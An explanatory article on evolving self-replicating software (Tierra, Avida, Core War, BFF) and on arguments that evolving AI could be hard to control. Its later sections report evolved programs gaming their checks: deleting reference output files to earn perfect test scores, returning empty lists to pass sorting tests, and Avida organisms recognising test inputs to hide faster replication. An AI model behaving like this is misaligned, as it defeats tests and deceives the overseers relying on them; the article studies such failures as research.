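# Evolving self-replicating software and the difficulty of steering it toward human goals

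## What is a digital organism, and when does software evolve?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with inherited variation, and so can evolve. Researchers keep populations of these programs inside simulated computers, where evolution runs fast enough to watch and they can read every program line by line. The best-known of these systems, Tierra and Avida, date from the early 1990s. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces speculation about self-reproducing, evolving machines back a century and a half, before computers existed. More recently, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution, and that people debating AI safety have given this too little attention.

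### The conditions for evolution

Evolution by natural selection has three requirements: something must produce copies of itself or be copied, the copies must differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies, and those differences must affect how many copies each one leaves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists the same requirements as four conditions, counting heredity and variation separately. None of them requires cells or intelligence, or even that the thing does its own copying.

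A photograph that people forward from phone to phone may exist in a million copies, but it cannot evolve because its copy fidelity (the share of copies identical to the original) is practically 100 per cent. If two photographs circulate, the funnier one will become more common, but the process ends there because no third one ever appears. Copying errors alone would not change much. Later copies would inherit an error that altered the shade of one pixel, but the error would not affect how often people forward the picture, so the altered version would spread or die out by chance.

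A genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds candidate solutions, can improve a bus timetable. The planner starts with, say, 200 random timetables, each a list of departure times. A program simulates a day's passengers for each timetable and turns their average wait into a score. It then picks timetables to breed from, favouring high scores, splices pairs of them together, shifts a few departures at random, and repeats the process hundreds of times. All three conditions hold, so the timetables evolve, and they improve. But they are not digital organisms, because each is an inert list that the algorithm copies, and the copying stops when the planner switches the algorithm off.

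A program of 50 instructions might copy itself, one instruction at a time, into free memory, where the copy starts to run and does the same. If the computer gives every program an equal share of processor time and occasionally makes a copying mistake, most mistakes will yield a program that crashes, but a rare one will drop five instructions that the program didn't need. The shorter program needs 45 steps per copy instead of 50, so in 450 steps its line doubles ten times and the parent's line nine times. The ratio of short to long programs therefore doubles every 450 steps. Starting from one short program among a thousand long ones, the two kinds become about equally common after ten such periods, or 4,500 steps, barring early bad luck. Memory fills up long before that, but the ratio shifts at the same rate if the system clears out programs without regard to their length. Shorter programs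 become more common even though nobody asked for them and no part of the system measures length.

### What the copies inherit

In the late 1940s, a few years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs in order to reproduce and evolve. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first self-reproducing machines, describes his design. A building unit reads a description on a tape and constructs whatever the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the building unit makes a second machine and the copying unit makes a second tape, which the new machine can use to reproduce in turn.

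The machine uses the tape both as instructions to interpret and as text to copy. Otherwise, a complete description of the machine would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

The same arrangement makes inheritance possible, as Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, explains. Call the building, copying and control units A, B and C, and add a part D that does some other job. Write Φ for the tape. If the passage about D changes to D′, the parent stays as it was, but reproduction now runs

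(A + B + C + D) + Φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + Φ(A + B + C + D′)

and every later generation has the new part. Damage to D itself, with the tape intact, dies with the machine that suffered it. Von Neumann wanted to set his machine apart from a growing crystal, which also reproduces its own form but only ever the same form.

The tape is the machine's genome, the part that passes to its copies and can change on the way. In software, the double use takes almost no extra work, since the processor executes a program's code and the copying loop reads the same code as data. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) still distinguishes the genome from the organism in Tierra and Avida, because the organism's behaviour appears only when a simulated processor executes the instructions in the genome.

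### Selection by score and selection by survival

The timetable and the self-copying program both undergo selection, but from different sources. For the timetable, somebody wrote a fitness function, which scores candidates to determine which ones to breed from. *Digital Ecosystems* (2011) gives a working example that uses combinations of software agents instead of departure times. A user lists the attributes he requires, and the system scores each combination against the list from 0 to 1. Combinations with higher scores are more likely to survive into the next generation, though even the best one may not.

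Below, "fitness" has its biological meaning, the average number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. A fitness function, by contrast, gives a score that affects the number of offspring only because the programmer has arranged it so. The self-copying program has no score. Its fitness depends on how fast it copies, how often its copies work, and how long it lasts before something overwrites it. All three depend on the memory and processor time available and on how other programs use them.

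*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls genetic algorithms artificial selection and self-replication natural selection, and lists some practical differences. A genetic algorithm is usually run centrally, with every individual scored at once, each generation replaced all at once and the population kept at a constant size. Self-replicators reproduce whenever they manage to, alongside whichever neighbours they happen to have, and their numbers rise and fall, sometimes to zero.

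Müller and his co-authors distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves and no person decides which survive. Darwin built his idea of natural selection on the work of animal and plant breeders, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), draws nearly the same distinction as Müller, between domestication and blind evolution. He adds that whether selection makes AI selfish or dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

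The names make the boundary seem clearer than it is. An experimenter who sets no goal still chooses the size of the memory and the rule for clearing it, and those choices favour some programs over others. The definitions depend on who controls the copying, which leaves people considerable room to shape the environment where it happens. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but complain that regulators could not apply it as it stands, because nobody has said what to measure.

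### Ecology among programs

An ecology here means a set of populations that affect one another's numbers by competing, exploiting or helping. Programs on one computer fit this definition. They compete because memory that one program fills is unavailable to the rest, and each additional program the processor runs slows the others. A digital parasite reproduces by using another program's code or computing time. For example, it might lack a copying loop and run its neighbour's. Two programs can also help each other if each supplies something the other needs to copy itself.

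All of this appeared in the first evolution experiments on a computer. *From Idea to Reality* describes how Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher, worked night shifts on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. He used a row of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. In the simplest version, which he had tried by hand on graph paper, a number n stayed where it was and also copied itself n squares along, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. A 3 in square 10 and a −2 in square 15 would both copy themselves into square 13. When two numbers collided like this, a different number went into the square as a mutation.

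These numbers reproduced, mutated and settled into a stable state, which disappointed Barricelli. He wrote that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would never become "anything more complex than plain numbers". So he changed the rule to let a number copy itself only if a "helper" number stood in a particular place nearby, and the helper determined where the copy went. Groups of numbers that helped one another copy then appeared and spread. Barricelli saw parasites among them, repair of damage, and one dominant group replacing another over thousands of generations. He set evolved groups against each other and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

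A few years later, Barricelli tried to get something useful out of the numbers. In runs on an IBM computer in New York in 1959 and 1960, when two groups of numbers competed for the same square, a simple board game decided which group got it. Part of each group's numbers served as its strategy. This falls between the two scenarios, since Barricelli chose the game but the numbers still copied themselves. Play improved in several runs, though not consistently, and in at least one a parasite evolved and disrupted the host's further improvement. The result is small and the system was primitive, but it is an early case of a population evolving something that interfered with a task set by a person.

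### Darwin and Core War

*Evolutionary Self-Replication* dates digital evolution from a game called Darwin, which is eight years too late. In the game, self-copying programs fought each other directly. Victor Vyssotsky proposed it at Bell Labs in August 1961, Douglas McIlroy coded the umpire the same night, and Robert Morris ended it about two weeks later with a program that nobody could beat. The three described the rules in a letter to a journal editor, *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971). Each player wrote a species of program and loaded copies into a shared stretch of memory, usually 10,000 locations. A program could query the umpire about what occupied a location, kill the occupant, or claim free space for a copy of itself. Each species also had up to twenty protected locations, and when a program probed one of them, control passed to the program it had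 targeted. The last surviving species won.

Morris's winner took up 44 memory locations. It found the start of an enemy program and attacked a location a small distance further in. If the attack succeeded, it used the same distance on the next victim. If it hit a protected location, it tried another distance on its next turn. New copies started with a distance that had worked. By the conditions above, most species in Darwin did not evolve during play, because improvement came from players who studied one another's code between games. Morris's species is a partial exception because the distance was a one-number genome, which copies inherited and which varied in ways that affected survival. According to the Bell Labs letter, when several versions of it with different protection met, their populations rose and fell in a cycle. Version A grew at the expense of B, which left A exposed to C. Which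 version did best depended on which others were common at the time.

Core War, which the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984, turned the idea into a lasting hobby. Two programs written in Redcode, a simplified assembly language, start at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 addresses, at least 1,000 apart. They take turns executing one instruction, and the first to reach an instruction that the machine cannot execute loses. If both are still running when time runs out, they draw. One early program, Dwarf, has four instructions and writes a zero, which the machine cannot execute, to every fifth address. Another, Imp, is a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself to the next address. When Imp copies itself over Dwarf, Dwarf's jump instruction usually leads to Imp's code, and Dwarf then runs as a second Imp. Later players found that programs that multiply, programs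 that search before they attack and programs that bomb blindly beat one another roughly as paper, scissors and stone do.

People wrote nearly all of these programs. When Steen Rasmussen at Los Alamos built a similar world in which programs arose without a programmer, nothing complex and stable evolved, because a random change to an instruction usually broke the program. Computer versions of von Neumann's machine have the same weakness. Rocha describes the trade-off behind it. The more exactly a language lets its user specify behaviour, the less damage a description in that language can tolerate. A population can therefore meet all three conditions and still fail to evolve complex, stable programs if too few of its mutants work. Thomas Ray, who designed Tierra, overcame this problem by changing the instruction language.

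### Two claims about evolved software

People who worry about evolving software usually make two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that evolved programs do things nobody intended. The genetic algorithm could produce a timetable with short average waits by skipping the stop where passengers wait longest. The planner could fix this nuisance by correcting the score and running the algorithm again, and the timetable would not copy itself in the meantime.

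The other claim is that people cannot easily steer a population of such programs, even when its behavior does not surprise them. An operator may understand why short programs are taking over a shared memory and still have no score to correct. He can delete programs or change the rules of the memory, but whatever survives will keep copying itself under the new conditions. Müller made this claim about AI in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, saying that evolving systems will be "particularly hard to control". Boudry does not dispute the danger of uncontrolled evolution, but he thinks that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective precautions where the possible damage is serious or irreversible.

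## What did self-replicating programs evolve into when nobody set them a goal?

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long, put one copy into an otherwise empty memory and let it run. He gave it no task and no score. Its descendants included parasites that reproduced by running other programs' code, programs that took over the parasites' processors, and programs that could copy themselves only in groups. Ray described the system, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) and *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992).

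### Tierra's virtual computer

Ray wanted to avoid the fragility of Rasmussen's programs at Los Alamos, so he simulated a computer whose language tolerates mutation better. Redcode, the language of Core War, has about ten basic instructions, but most carry one or two numbers, and Ray estimated that counting each combination separately gives about 10¹¹ instructions. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, and none carries a number, so a mutation always yields another valid instruction. Programs build any number they use in a register, a small store inside the processor. Ray's first program, for example, makes a 4 by setting a register to 1 and doubling it twice.

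The other change is in how jumps find their destination. In most machine code, a jump gives a numerical address, so inserting an instruction can make the jump land in the wrong place. A jump in Tierra instead comes with a template, a short pattern built from two do-nothing instructions called 0 and 1. The system searches outward from the jump for the nearest complementary pattern, such as 1110 for the template 0001, and the program continues from there. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind where their surfaces fit, without using addresses.

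All the programs share a memory that holds about 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each program has its own simulated processor and its own block of memory, which only it can write to, and it can request a second block for an offspring. Any program's processor can read and run the code in another program's block. The real computer gives each simulated processor a slice of time in turn. Ray could make all slices equal, which favours short programs, or make them proportional to program length, which removes that advantage.

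When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them from the head of a queue. New programs join at the back. A program moves forward one place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and back one place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that are hard to execute. The reaper therefore removes faulty programs early and most others when they are old, regardless of what they do.

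The system introduces random changes in three ways. It flips a bit somewhere in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in 12 to one in 31 offspring of an 80-instruction program is copied with a flipped bit. Finally, instructions sometimes misfire, for example by adding 0 or 2 instead of 1.

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, to debug the simulator, and it can only copy itself. It finds the template 1111 that marks its beginning and the template 1110 that marks its end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory that long. Then it calls a copying procedure, marked 1100, which copies one instruction at a time. A divide instruction gives the offspring its own processor, and the parent goes back to request another block. The first copy takes 839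 steps and each later one 813, because the ancestor measures itself only once. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 programs fill the memory and the reaper starts removing programs.

### Parasites, hosts and cheats

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The copying procedure is labelled 1100, and if the third symbol flips, the label becomes 1110, which is also the end marker. The mutant then measures its length only up to this label, as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacks the copying procedure. This short program can't reproduce alone in the soup, but among ancestors its call for the template 1100 leads to a neighbour's copying procedure if one lies within the search limit, which Ray usually set at 200 to 400 instructions. That procedure copies whatever the caller's registers point to, in this case the 45-instruction program, and then returns control to the caller.

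The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps per instruction, so copying a 45-instruction parasite takes about 450 steps, compared with about 800 for the whole ancestor. With equal time slices, this gives the parasite a large advantage. The parasite runs the host's copying code on its own processor, so it doesn't harm the host directly, but the two compete for memory. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying procedure within reach, so their calls produce errors and the reaper deletes them. The hosts then recover. With mutation switched off, Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than half an hour on the laptop he used for development.

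Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, its line reproduced for a while and then died out. In the same test with the ancestor, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely. His papers give no mechanism for the resistance, but a resistant host benefits by keeping memory that parasites would otherwise fill. Programs of this length dominated some runs for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite invaded successfully. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing a single instruction, and it coexisted with the resistant host in a stable cycle. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction programs against that host, and none could invade.

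Hyper-parasites resisted parasites, took their processor time, and drove them to extinction. One hyper-parasite, 80 instructions long, differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. Its copying procedure jumps to its own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. After each copy, the program measures itself again, which fills the registers with its own location and length. A parasite's processor that enters this code therefore goes on to copy the hyper-parasite. By the ancestor's figures, measuring again takes about 26 extra steps per copy, which is little compared with the gain of a second processor. Ray's *hyper-parasites* (1996) illustrates the result, with one program producing two offspring at the same time. In *Ecological Evolution* (1996), Ray named processor time as one of the two resources that programs can take from one another. The other is code, which the parasites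 took.

Their success left the soup full of closely related programs, and a 61-instruction type that depended on such neighbours soon became dominant. It jumps to a template at its end when it should return to its beginning. If a similar program lies directly before it in memory, the processor lands in that neighbour's tail, runs off the end and reaches the beginning of the original program. Without the neighbour, the program cannot reproduce. Ray thought cooperation was an advantage because it allowed shorter genomes, and these programs were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. They had cut their templates from four symbols to three, which left eight possible patterns instead of sixteen. Using one another's tails to complete jumps compensated for some of the resulting mix-ups.

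A cheat of 27 instructions then exploited the handover between cooperators. It sits between two of them, intercepts a processor moving from one to the other, and loads the registers with its own location and length, so the next cooperator's code copies the cheat. It is a third of the ancestor's length and takes little time to copy, but it needs cooperators nearby to reproduce.

The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers that Ray used for long runs. No fixed score could have ranked these programs in advance, because the 45-instruction parasite does well among ancestors, does badly among the 79s, and cannot reproduce alone. Parasites also helped keep the population varied. Ray started one run with hosts of twenty different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated it with a parasite added,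 sixteen lengths remained, counting the parasite's. He reports only one run of each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### More processor time, and variation that Ray had not supplied

Programs in Tierra also exploited Ray's rules. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, he examined a program whose genome had 36 instructions but which requested a block of 72 for each offspring. Time slices in that run were proportional to block size, a setting meant to keep selection from favoring either short or long programs. By claiming twice the memory it needed, the program got twice the processor time. Ray had written no score for programs to inflate, but his rule used block size as a measure of program length, and this program's block no longer matched its genome.

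The same program had a better copying loop. The ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the top. The descendant copies three instructions on each pass, a technique programmers call loop unrolling, so it spends less time checking and jumping. It takes six steps to copy each instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten, even though some of its steps only correct for the doubled block. Ray remarked that the evolved version was so muddled that a human would be unlikely to write it that way.

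When Ray favoured short programs, the genomes shrank. The shortest self-sufficient program had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Genomes shrank fastest without endangering the population when one in four individuals had a copying error each generation. At two or four times that mutation rate, the population often died out. In the 1991 paper, Ray also describes two populations that died out after long runs at an unchanged mutation rate. Their genomes had grown about tenfold, so each copy contained more errors, until the last programs produced only sterile offspring.

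Once the population had become complex enough, turning off mutation no longer stopped evolution. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, which rearranged genomes on a large scale. Ray suspected that the parasites could not distinguish live code from dead or half-copied code, but he had not worked out the mechanism. To study population cycles without evolution, he had to set the mutation rate to zero and also require offspring to be identical to their parents.

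Ray attributed Tierra's inventiveness to its lack of a goal, which let programs adapt to one another in ways nobody would have thought to reward. He also quoted Cariani, who wrote that robots whose criteria of success evolve "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes" because their criteria might diverge from ours. Cariani's remark concerned usefulness, not harm. To get useful work out of Tierra, Ray proposed inserting application code into the genomes and giving programs processor time in proportion to how well the code performed.

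### Avida and its parasites

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown built a reward of this sort into Avida, which they developed at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Like Tierra, Avida starts from a handwritten ancestor, but each organism has a protected memory. By default, other organisms cannot read it, write to it or run the code in it, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot evolve. Each organism has a simulated processor, which runs faster if the organism performs logical tasks.

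An Avida organism receives random binary numbers and has one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. From 1100 and 1010 it makes 0111. Applying NAND to 0111 and itself gives 1000, which has a 1 only where both original numbers had one. Two NANDs therefore make the operation AND, and longer chains produce every other logical operation. When an organism outputs the correct result for a rewarded task, its processor runs faster, so it leaves more offspring. Avida lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios because the experimenter sets the reward for each task, but the organisms still copy themselves, and anything else that helps copying spreads too. One population evolved to stop replicating while an experimenter tested it.

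Researchers had to add parasites to Avida to study them. A parasite in Avida is a self-copying program that lives inside a host as an extra thread, a separate line of execution that uses some of the host's processor time. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues had already used Avida to study how programs come to run several threads of their own. A parasite can enter a host only if both perform at least one task in common. Suppose that most hosts perform AND, and a parasite that performs AND is spreading. A mutant host that performs OR instead escapes infection and becomes more common, until a parasite that performs OR appears. Hosts that resist infection by performing more or harder tasks usually need a longer genome, which slows their copying.

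Zaman and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, compared hosts that evolved with parasites to hosts that evolved without them. The hosts with parasites came to perform far more complex tasks. The researchers attributed this to parasite populations keeping the ability to infect earlier kinds of host. Hosts could not escape by going back to an old combination of simple tasks, and those that did escape performed harder tasks. Mutations in these hosts were also more likely to change which tasks they performed, so evolving with parasites had made them better at producing new variants.

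Parasites had a broader effect in Avida than in Tierra, where they mostly changed how programs copied themselves. In Avida, they led hosts to evolve difficult computations that were less useful to hosts without parasites. But the researchers wrote the list of tasks and made infection depend on it, so the result shows how parasites affect evolution once the rules allow them.

*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna et al., 2013) describes how to build webs of interacting species on the same principle. A plant-like organism and a pollinator-like one can draw on separate resources, and when they meet, each gains processor time for the tasks they have in common. Predators can evolve from prey through a mutation that inserts an attack instruction, which kills a neighbour and gives the attacker part of the neighbour's accumulated resources. The software records every infection and kill,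 so researchers can reconstruct the complete network, which they can rarely do in a forest or a lake. Under the right conditions, some parasitic relationships can become mutually beneficial.

These systems are easy to study afterwards because their record is complete, but predicting what they will do is harder. Dolson and Ofria (2021), in *Digital Evolution for Ecology*, note that adding a single property, such as a spatial layout that limits who meets whom, will often completely change the outcome of an ecological process. They recommend digital organisms because an experimenter can rerun a population many times with one property altered, which is impractical over the long periods and large areas that ecological processes often span.

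### Replicators without an ancestor

Tierra and Avida both start with a working replicator written by a person, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs run in BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which move two pointers along the string, increase or decrease a byte by 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form a loop. The other bytes do nothing when executed.

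The system repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, and runs the result as one 128-byte program until it finishes or has read 8,192 characters. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population. Code and data occupy the same string, so a run can change either half. The system never adds, removes or scores programs. A replicator is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself.

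To detect when a replicator had taken over the soup, the researchers compared how varied its individual bytes were with how far a compression program could shrink the whole soup. Random bytes are varied and barely compress. A soup full of copies of one string may still contain many different bytes, but it shrinks to almost nothing. The difference between the two measures therefore stays near zero for random bytes and jumps when a replicator takes over.

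It jumped within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing, in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355. Zeros spread through the soup for a time, and then a new family of replicators took over. The team also extracted one replicator to watch it work. It wrote its copy backwards, but the copy worked because the instructions read the same in both directions.

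The team tested whether a replicator might simply have been present in the random starting material. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs. When they planted one handwritten replicator, 22 per cent did, so 128 epochs is often long enough for a replicator to take over. With random mutation switched off and the sequence of pairings fixed, takeovers still happened in about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

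A follow-up by some of the same researchers has weakened that conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only once it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a test that detects the first one. It pairs a program with random noise, then pairs the resulting copy with new noise, and continues for five rounds in several parallel chains. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes are preserved. In the interacting soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with about 29 million when strings were generated uniformly at random. But when the researchers made half the bytes instructions, random generation needed only 450,000, and adding one particular byte that helps align the pointers cut this to 94,000.

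Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators. If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, a soup of 131,072 random programs would contain one from the start in about 1 of every 220 runs. That roughly fits how rarely replicators took over early in the 2024 study, though the two studies used somewhat different versions of the language. Interaction matters once a replicator exists, because it can spread only by overwriting other programs. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far the soup could combine previously copied pieces into larger ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits Koza with having already found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search and evolved them further.

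The odds that replicators emerge depend heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes. No replicator emerged there on its own, even after billions of executions, and none emerged in a variant where a replicator needs only 25 bytes. Yet when the team planted a replicator in either version, it often took over the whole soup quickly. A population may therefore be free of replicators only because nobody has introduced one.

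Replicators kept competing after they had taken over. On a grid where programs could interact only with near neighbours, replicators spread in a wave, and different kinds could occupy different areas. The Forth grid still contained several slightly different replicators after 20,000 steps. These developments are modest compared with Tierra's hyper-parasites and cheats, but these replicators arose from random bytes.

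### An arms race written by language models

Earlier attempts to evolve Core War programs succeeded mostly in small memories. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) replaced random mutation with a large language model. The model is given a short Redcode manual and told either to write a new program or to improve an existing one. Ray had dealt with fragile code by redesigning the language, but here the model's ability to program makes a working mutant more likely.

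The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to hold their place because their rivals adapt too. A run starts with one program, called a warrior. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to beat all the previous ones. Within a round, it groups candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best one in each group. This preserves some weak but unusual warriors that may lead to strong ones later.

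A single round produced specialists. Together, the warriors from single-round runs beat or drew with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent. Over many rounds, the winners did better against a wide range of human-written warriors they had not faced before. Independent runs also produced warriors that behaved increasingly alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

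This arms race had an explicit goal, because the system used a fitness function to rank and select the candidates. It therefore belongs to the breeder scenario, even though the opponents kept changing. The design also damps the race, because each new winner changes the task less as the list of past winners grows, and keeping all of them in play discourages the paper, scissors and stone pattern that players had found in Core War. Programs that only had to survive whichever others were present might not settle down in the same way. Still, the agreement between separate runs suggests that the general form of some arms race outcomes may be predictable. The team could also estimate a warrior's general strength from its code alone, though the estimate accounted for only 46 per cent of the variation.

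### Where the novelty ran out

None of these worlds has kept producing new kinds of organism the way life on Earth has. In Tierra runs that favoured short programs, the programs eventually stopped shrinking, but at different lengths even under the same settings: 22 instructions in one run, 27 or 30 in others. Programs stuck at 30 could not reach the shorter solution through a series of small improvements. In runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed in the eighties while between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions were executed. Within another million or two, they rose to roughly 400 to 800, and Ray never saw them leave that range.

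He hoped that programs adapting to one another would go on generating complexity, but his longest neutral runs, at 2.86 billion instructions, were too short to show whether they would. In 1997, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared evolutionary activity in an artificial system with the fossil record and concluded that Tierra-like systems lack the continuing innovation seen in living things. The system they measured, Evita, had little interaction between organisms and no parasites, so it left out the main source of novelty in Tierra. But in 2003 Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's own organisms and did not find it growing either. How to make artificial evolution continue indefinitely remains an open problem.

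The fact that novelty ran out is a reason to worry less about evolving software, though perhaps not much less. Programs can evolve behavior their operator dislikes without being endlessly inventive. Parasites, resistance and the doubled share of processor time all appeared long before novelty ran out, some within minutes.

The other limit is that these organisms depend on simulated computers. Ray chose a virtual machine partly for containment, because code evolving on a real machine might produce viruses that change too much to eradicate. He told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger that outside the simulator the creatures are just data, no more dangerous than a text file. He later planned to run Tierra across the internet, again inside virtual machines. He also doubted that real machine code could support much evolution, which would make the precaution unnecessary. Agüera y Arcas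 and colleagues report replicators that arose in the instruction set of the Zilog Z80, a commercial microprocessor. This is some evidence against that view, though these replicators also arose in an emulator.

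## What happens when an experimenter sets a goal or blocks a trait?

Ray set Tierra's programs no goal, but most people who evolve software have one, and they write a fitness function to score programs against it. The programs that evolve often score well without doing what the experimenter intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for cases they had run into, received 90 submissions and published 32. Until then these stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth, because scientific papers usually report the final experiment and leave out the ones that went wrong.

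The collection sorts its examples into four categories. In the first, a misspecified fitness function rewards something other than what the experimenter meant. In the second, called "unintended debugging", evolved programs exploit an unnoticed fault in the simulator or the hardware. In the third, programs solve the problem legitimately, but better or more strangely than anyone expected. In the fourth, the results resemble living things, as Tierra's parasites did. One team searched for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk for each combination of the times its feet spent on the ground. They assumed it couldn't walk without using its feet, but the search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

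### Faulty scores and faulty simulators

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, built from blocks, to jump as high as possible. His first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some creatures jumped, but others were tall towers that stood still. So he changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest, which a motionless tower can't increase. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, its lowest starting block, up into the air.

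Both scores describe jumping well enough only for the kinds of bodies Krcah had in mind, and a tall body that falls over is easier to evolve than one that can jump. Karl Sims had the same problem in 1994 when he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, so he had to let each creature settle before the simulation began measuring its movement.

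In a 1997 case, Robert Feldt's evolved programs exploited a fault in a simulator. He was evolving software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that the aircraft hooks. A good program stops the plane quickly while putting little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but he had nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. It stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a force too large to store rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter. The programs had evolved to brake so violently that the simulator recorded no force.

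Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked and the score kept rising. Exploiting this bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers who had worked on a version of the game decades earlier did not know about the bug.

Evolution can also work against an experimenter whose scoring method is sound. In early attempts to evolve computer programs, the programs kept growing until the runs became very slow, although length earned no points. Most of the added code did nothing. Longer programs spread because a random change usually landed in this idle code and left their offspring working just as well, while the same change often broke a compact program. In another experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting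 better results, but the population evolved to stop mutating. Most mutations do immediate harm, and the benefit of a rare good one comes too late to protect the programs that mutate.

### Program repair

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. A user supplies a set of tests, and programs that pass more of them leave more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and programs evolved that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

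One test compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to every program, including those that had not inherited the change that caused the deletion.

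In each case, the researchers eventually got a working repair by fixing the test or forbidding the trick. This is much easier when they can stop the programs from reproducing by ending the run.

### Ofria's isolated test

Charles Ofria was using Avida to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They can perform rewarded tasks, which lets them copy themselves faster, or they can evolve genomes that mutations damage less. Ofria wanted to see the second effect by itself, so he tried to remove every mutation that made an organism copy faster.

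Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb, although this rule should have prevented any increase.

After some confusion, Ofria traced the cause to the numbers that organisms receive as input for their tasks. These numbers vary in the ordinary environment but were the same in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test numbers, so they showed no improvement and passed. Back in the population, they performed their tasks and copied themselves faster than their parents had.

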